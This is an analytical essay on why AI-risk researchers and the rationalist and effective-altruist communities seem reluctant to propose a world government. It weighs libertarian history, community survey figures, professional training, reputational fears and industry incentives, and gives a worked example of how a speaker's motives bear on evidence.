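In the 1990s much of the discussion of superintelligence took place among the extropians, who hoped to use technology to live far longer and become more than human. Their leading thinker, the philosopher Max More, argued in *Order Without Orderers* (1991) that people with such ambitions should accept "spontaneous order" as a constraint on how they pursued them. Spontaneous order arises from many separate decisions without anyone planning the whole, as prices do in a market.

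This left little room for a world state. According to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, More rejected the *Star Trek* picture of humanity united under one wise government. He drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge is scattered throughout society. A *Wired* profile quoted in The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* contrasted the extropians' hopes with "massive legal structures imposed from above by the State".

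The extropians overlapped with the cypherpunks, who promoted strong encryption as a defence against surveillance. Cypherpunk ideas later helped produce Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, the field in which Vitalik Buterin became known. People with that background would find Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon especially repellent.

Several people who shaped the debate about AI risk took part. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Wei Dai among the members. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More also recalls Bostrom and Yudkowsky taking part. The forum post *a double feature on the extropians* credits the group with great influence on effective altruism and on the rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong.

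Joining a mailing list doesn't make someone a libertarian, though, and these members later came to hold very different views on global governance. Hanson remained wary of world government, but Bostrom made a case for much stronger global governance and Yudkowsky came to favour an enforced worldwide ban.

Even Hayek's ideas can be used to argue for world government as well as against it. In *AI will create a World Government*, Straus (2025) counts him among the liberals who thought a world federation was the only way to secure both life and individual liberty.

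Libertarian politics explains the views of the outspoken opponents much better than it explains everyone else's reluctance. Hanson and Bryan Caplan teach in the same economics department, the Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank, and Peter Thiel has called himself a libertarian. Much of the published case against world government comes from them.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson openly calls his department "famously libertarian", but he rests his own view on practical judgements and accepts that futarchy might bring larger alliances "or even a world government". This suggests that evidence could change his mind. Still, he worries about both incompetent and competent world governments, so a sceptic might suspect that he reached the conclusion before he had the reasons.

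### What surveys show about politics now

Libertarians were the largest political group in LessWrong's first user survey, in 2009. *Survey Results* counts 62 of them among the 138 people who gave a readable answer. The table compares that survey with four later ones.

| Year | People who answered | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 138 | 45% | 38% | 12% |
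| 2012 | 1,155 | 31% | 37% | 28% |
| 2022 | 165 | 34% | 27% | 23% |
| 2023 | 493 | 25% | 32% | 29% |
| 2024 | 258 | 28% | 36% | 21% |

The 2022 figures are the least reliable of the later ones because few people answered and, according to *2022 Survey Results*, the organiser made a mistake with the "Other" option. Respondents to all five surveys were self-selected, and most were not AI safety researchers.

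Neighbouring communities lean further left. In a 2024 survey of 2,078 effective altruists, 70 per cent placed themselves on the left and 7 per cent called themselves libertarian. Among readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten who answered its 2025 survey, 65 per cent were Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, according to *the general social survey and the acx survey*. Another 22 per cent chose "Other", which included both libertarians and socialists.

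If libertarian politics were the main cause of the reluctance, members who aren't libertarians should be much keener on world government. None of these surveys asked about world government, but a rough calculation shows that libertarians alone could account for only a minority of the reluctance. If nine in ten LessWrong users declined to support a world government, including every libertarian, then on the 2024 figures 28 of every 90 reluctant users would be libertarians. Among effective altruists, the same assumption gives 7 of every 90.

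The early libertarians may still have influenced readers who didn't share their politics. In the 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays setting out his ideas. Only about 8 per cent had been around when he was first publishing them on a blog. Newcomers could therefore have inherited the founders' sense of which solutions deserved attention.

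But many of those founders' readers who disliked big government were evidently prepared to consider a future in which one AI had more power than any government. In 2009, three-quarters of the 114 respondents with an opinion preferred Yudkowsky's account of the singularity, in which a single AI might outgrow everyone else, to Hanson's.

Distrust of government also extends well beyond libertarians. The 2023 survey asked people to rate the statement "The government knows well how to balance costs and benefits" on a five-point scale. The average was 2.0, and at least three-quarters of the answers were at the midpoint or below. People who disagree with the statement have reason to doubt that a world government would be competent, whatever party they vote for. They may be right about governments, so their distrust could be a reasoned judgement as well as a political habit.

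### Do people favour the problems they trained to solve?

Engineers may prefer engineering solutions, and mathematicians may see a problem that needs a proof. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 58 per cent of the 267 people who named their field worked or studied in computing, while seven named law and four named philosophy. A community like this will produce many ideas about training AI systems and few about the voting rules of a world parliament.

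Funding may strengthen the habit. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (AlgorithmWatch, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. OpenAI has also offered grants for technical work on making superhuman AI safe, and an international coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists backs Britain's Alignment Project. A young researcher can therefore build a career in alignment but would struggle to find a job drafting a world constitution. This doesn't show that funders rejected governance, since they may have paid for technical research because they thought it would work.

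If training were the main cause of the reluctance, people who study politics and history should favour world government more. Some are more interested in global institutions. In his book *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), the historian Bess sets out "four gradations of shared governance" and an incremental route to a new global framework, although he calls the international dimension the place "where every solution stumbles". In *The Time of Perils* (2025), Jebari and Adler use theories of international relations to argue that the world will probably unite under shared institutions if humanity survives.

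However, most scholars of international relations don't support a coercive world state either, and John McGinnis, a law professor, preferred research grants to a global ban. Political training seems to make people think more about global institutions without making them want a world government. Profession therefore better explains why technologists neglect global institutions than why they reject world government.

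If profession alone explained the reluctance, we would also expect technical researchers to stick to technical work whatever they learned. But MIRI turned to policy after losing hope that alignment research would succeed in time. The field's technical majority had also shrunk by 2025. Newcomers with different training may explain some of that change, but not MIRI's decision.

One anecdote shows how hard it is to separate the influence of training from that of argument. A technical AI safety researcher who was deciding on a next career step listed the beliefs behind the choice, including that coordination to stop AI seemed impossible without a world government and mass surveillance. The researcher had considered world government and took its apparent impossibility or undesirability as a reason to keep doing technical work. This reasoning may have led to the career choice, or technical training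 may have made the reasoning unusually easy to accept.

### Do people avoid the phrase?

Conspiracy theorists have claimed for decades that a secret elite is building a world government, which they often call the New World Order. Some versions of this theory are antisemitic. A researcher who wants ministers to take AI seriously has good reason to avoid sounding like a member of that supposed elite or a believer in the conspiracy.

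Even proposals milder than world government attract suspicion. The AI companies' staff letter drew complaints of "international tyranny", and the headline of Merion West's interview with David Krueger mentions a possible "political power grab", although Krueger wants limits on AI and not a world state. The interviewer admits to a conservative distrust of political intervention but supports strict international controls on nuclear weapons. People with similar views might accept a strong authority over one technology but reject the same authority if it were called a world government.

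If reputation is important, we would expect people to propose the powers of a world authority under another name. Mark Gubrud's "single global regime" may be an example. But people also use different words because they mean different things. OpenAI's founders proposed an "international authority" over only the most advanced AI projects, so calling it a world government would have been misleading.

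An anonymous survey could test the explanation by asking some researchers about a "world government" and others about an unnamed body with the same powers. If the second group were much more favourable, the phrase would account for part of the reluctance. Until someone runs such a survey, the evidence for this explanation is almost entirely anecdotal.

Some of the silence may also reflect unfamiliarity rather than concealment. Straus says that the idea of using world government to control dangerous technology has faded from discussion since the 1960s. Someone who entered AI research in 2015 may never have read a serious case for it.

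### Who gains from weak rules?

AI companies and their investors have an obvious interest in avoiding an authority that could close their data centres. But some critics accuse the companies of wanting regulation. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, responded to a statement by industry leaders and researchers that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They argued that the industry leaders had proposed rules that would "further cement their power", and wanted to profit from a dangerous technology while the public trusted them to control it.

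Lazar and colleagues also argued that if industry leaders really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. Since the leaders had not done so, the three writers concluded that most signatories thought the danger was still some way off.

The companies usually answer that stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful rivals. OpenAI's founders anticipated the charge that they wanted to burden smaller competitors. Their 2023 proposal for an inspectorate would have let companies and open-source projects build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. The proposal would have placed most of the burden on the leading companies, including OpenAI, but could still have made it harder for a newcomer to join them.

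An explanation that covers both support for regulation and opposition to it predicts very little. A more specific version is that companies will accept rules that let them stay in business and resist rules that would replace them. This fits the record fairly well. Inspectors, safety tests and speed limits would all leave the present companies in place, while a single international laboratory such as MAGIC would take over their most valuable work. OpenAI's founders mentioned that governments could merge the existing projects, but only as one option, and the companies didn't pursue it in their 2026 requests.

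Some company leaders also describe AI as a contest between nations, which gives them a patriotic reason to keep building it. Dario Amodei fears that an authoritarian government could use advanced AI to make its rule permanent or dominate other countries. Critics answer that a government can repress its own people without planning to attack anyone else. They also point to the security dilemma, in which one country arms for defence, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. Amodei didn't mention the United Nations in his 19,000-word essay on AI's dangers, but by September 2026 he was asking its Security Council for common standards.

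The national contest is real, even though it is useful to the companies. Both governments treat AI as a source of power, and the Soviet Union and the United States competed over nuclear weapons when there were no AI companies to encourage them.

Commercial interest can't be the general explanation, because people with little to gain share the reluctance. Hanson and Caplan, for example, are academics. MIRI is a non-profit that wants to ban the industry's most ambitious product, yet it proposes a treaty rather than a world state. Lazar and colleagues, who distrust AI companies, don't ask for a world government either.

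Non-profit researchers aren't entirely independent of the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune financed Open Philanthropy, was also an early investor in Anthropic. This connection might make some grant recipients gentler towards AI companies, but it can't explain MIRI's position, because a ban on superintelligence would hurt such investments at least as much as many forms of world government would.

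### What a motive can and cannot show

Even if Caplan opposed world government only because he was a libertarian, his argument that totalitarian regimes usually soften when new leaders take over would be just as good, because anyone can check it against the history of the Soviet Union and China. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

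People's motives affect how much we should learn from the mere fact that they hold an opinion. In the table, we start out 50 per cent confident that a world authority over AI is a bad idea, and then hear one person's view. The probabilities are invented.

| What we hear | Chance of hearing it if the idea is bad | Chance of hearing it if the idea is good | Our belief afterwards that the idea is bad |
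|---|---|---|---|
| A company chief opposes it | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| An academic with no stake opposes it | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| A company chief supports it | 5% | 10% | 33% |

We learn almost nothing from the chief's opposition, because the chief would probably have opposed the authority anyway, but we learn much more from support that really goes against the company's interest. That is why the dispute over OpenAI's 2023 proposal matters. The founders' support for an inspectorate was good evidence that they feared superintelligence if the inspectorate would have hurt OpenAI, but much weaker evidence if it would have protected OpenAI from competitors, as Lazar and colleagues might suspect.

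Motives also matter when we can't check a claim ourselves. If a company says inspectors could not examine its models without exposing trade secrets, outsiders may have to rely on its word, and its interest in the answer is a good reason to demand an independent test. The same applies to a government that says it can't verify a rival's promises.

Supporters of world government need the same scrutiny. Straus writes for CWPS, whose cause is much older than modern AI, and his list of dangers includes nuclear weapons, self-replicating nanotechnology and artificial "mirror life". He also says the movement's contributions on AI could have "real resonance, unlike, sadly, discussion of decades-old proposals". A movement that offers one remedy for so many dangers would probably have recommended it for AI too, whether or not it suited the problem, so we can learn about as little from its support as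 from a company's opposition.

This doesn't refute Straus's argument, just as Caplan's libertarianism doesn't refute his. A movement may keep recommending the same remedy because the same problem, rivalry between states, keeps making new technologies dangerous.

Shared motives can do more damage by affecting which arguments people develop. If most people who think about AI risk are programmers who distrust governments, they will find many flaws in a world authority and spend little time trying to fix them. Each flaw may be real, but the lack of a good design would then be weak evidence that nobody could produce one.
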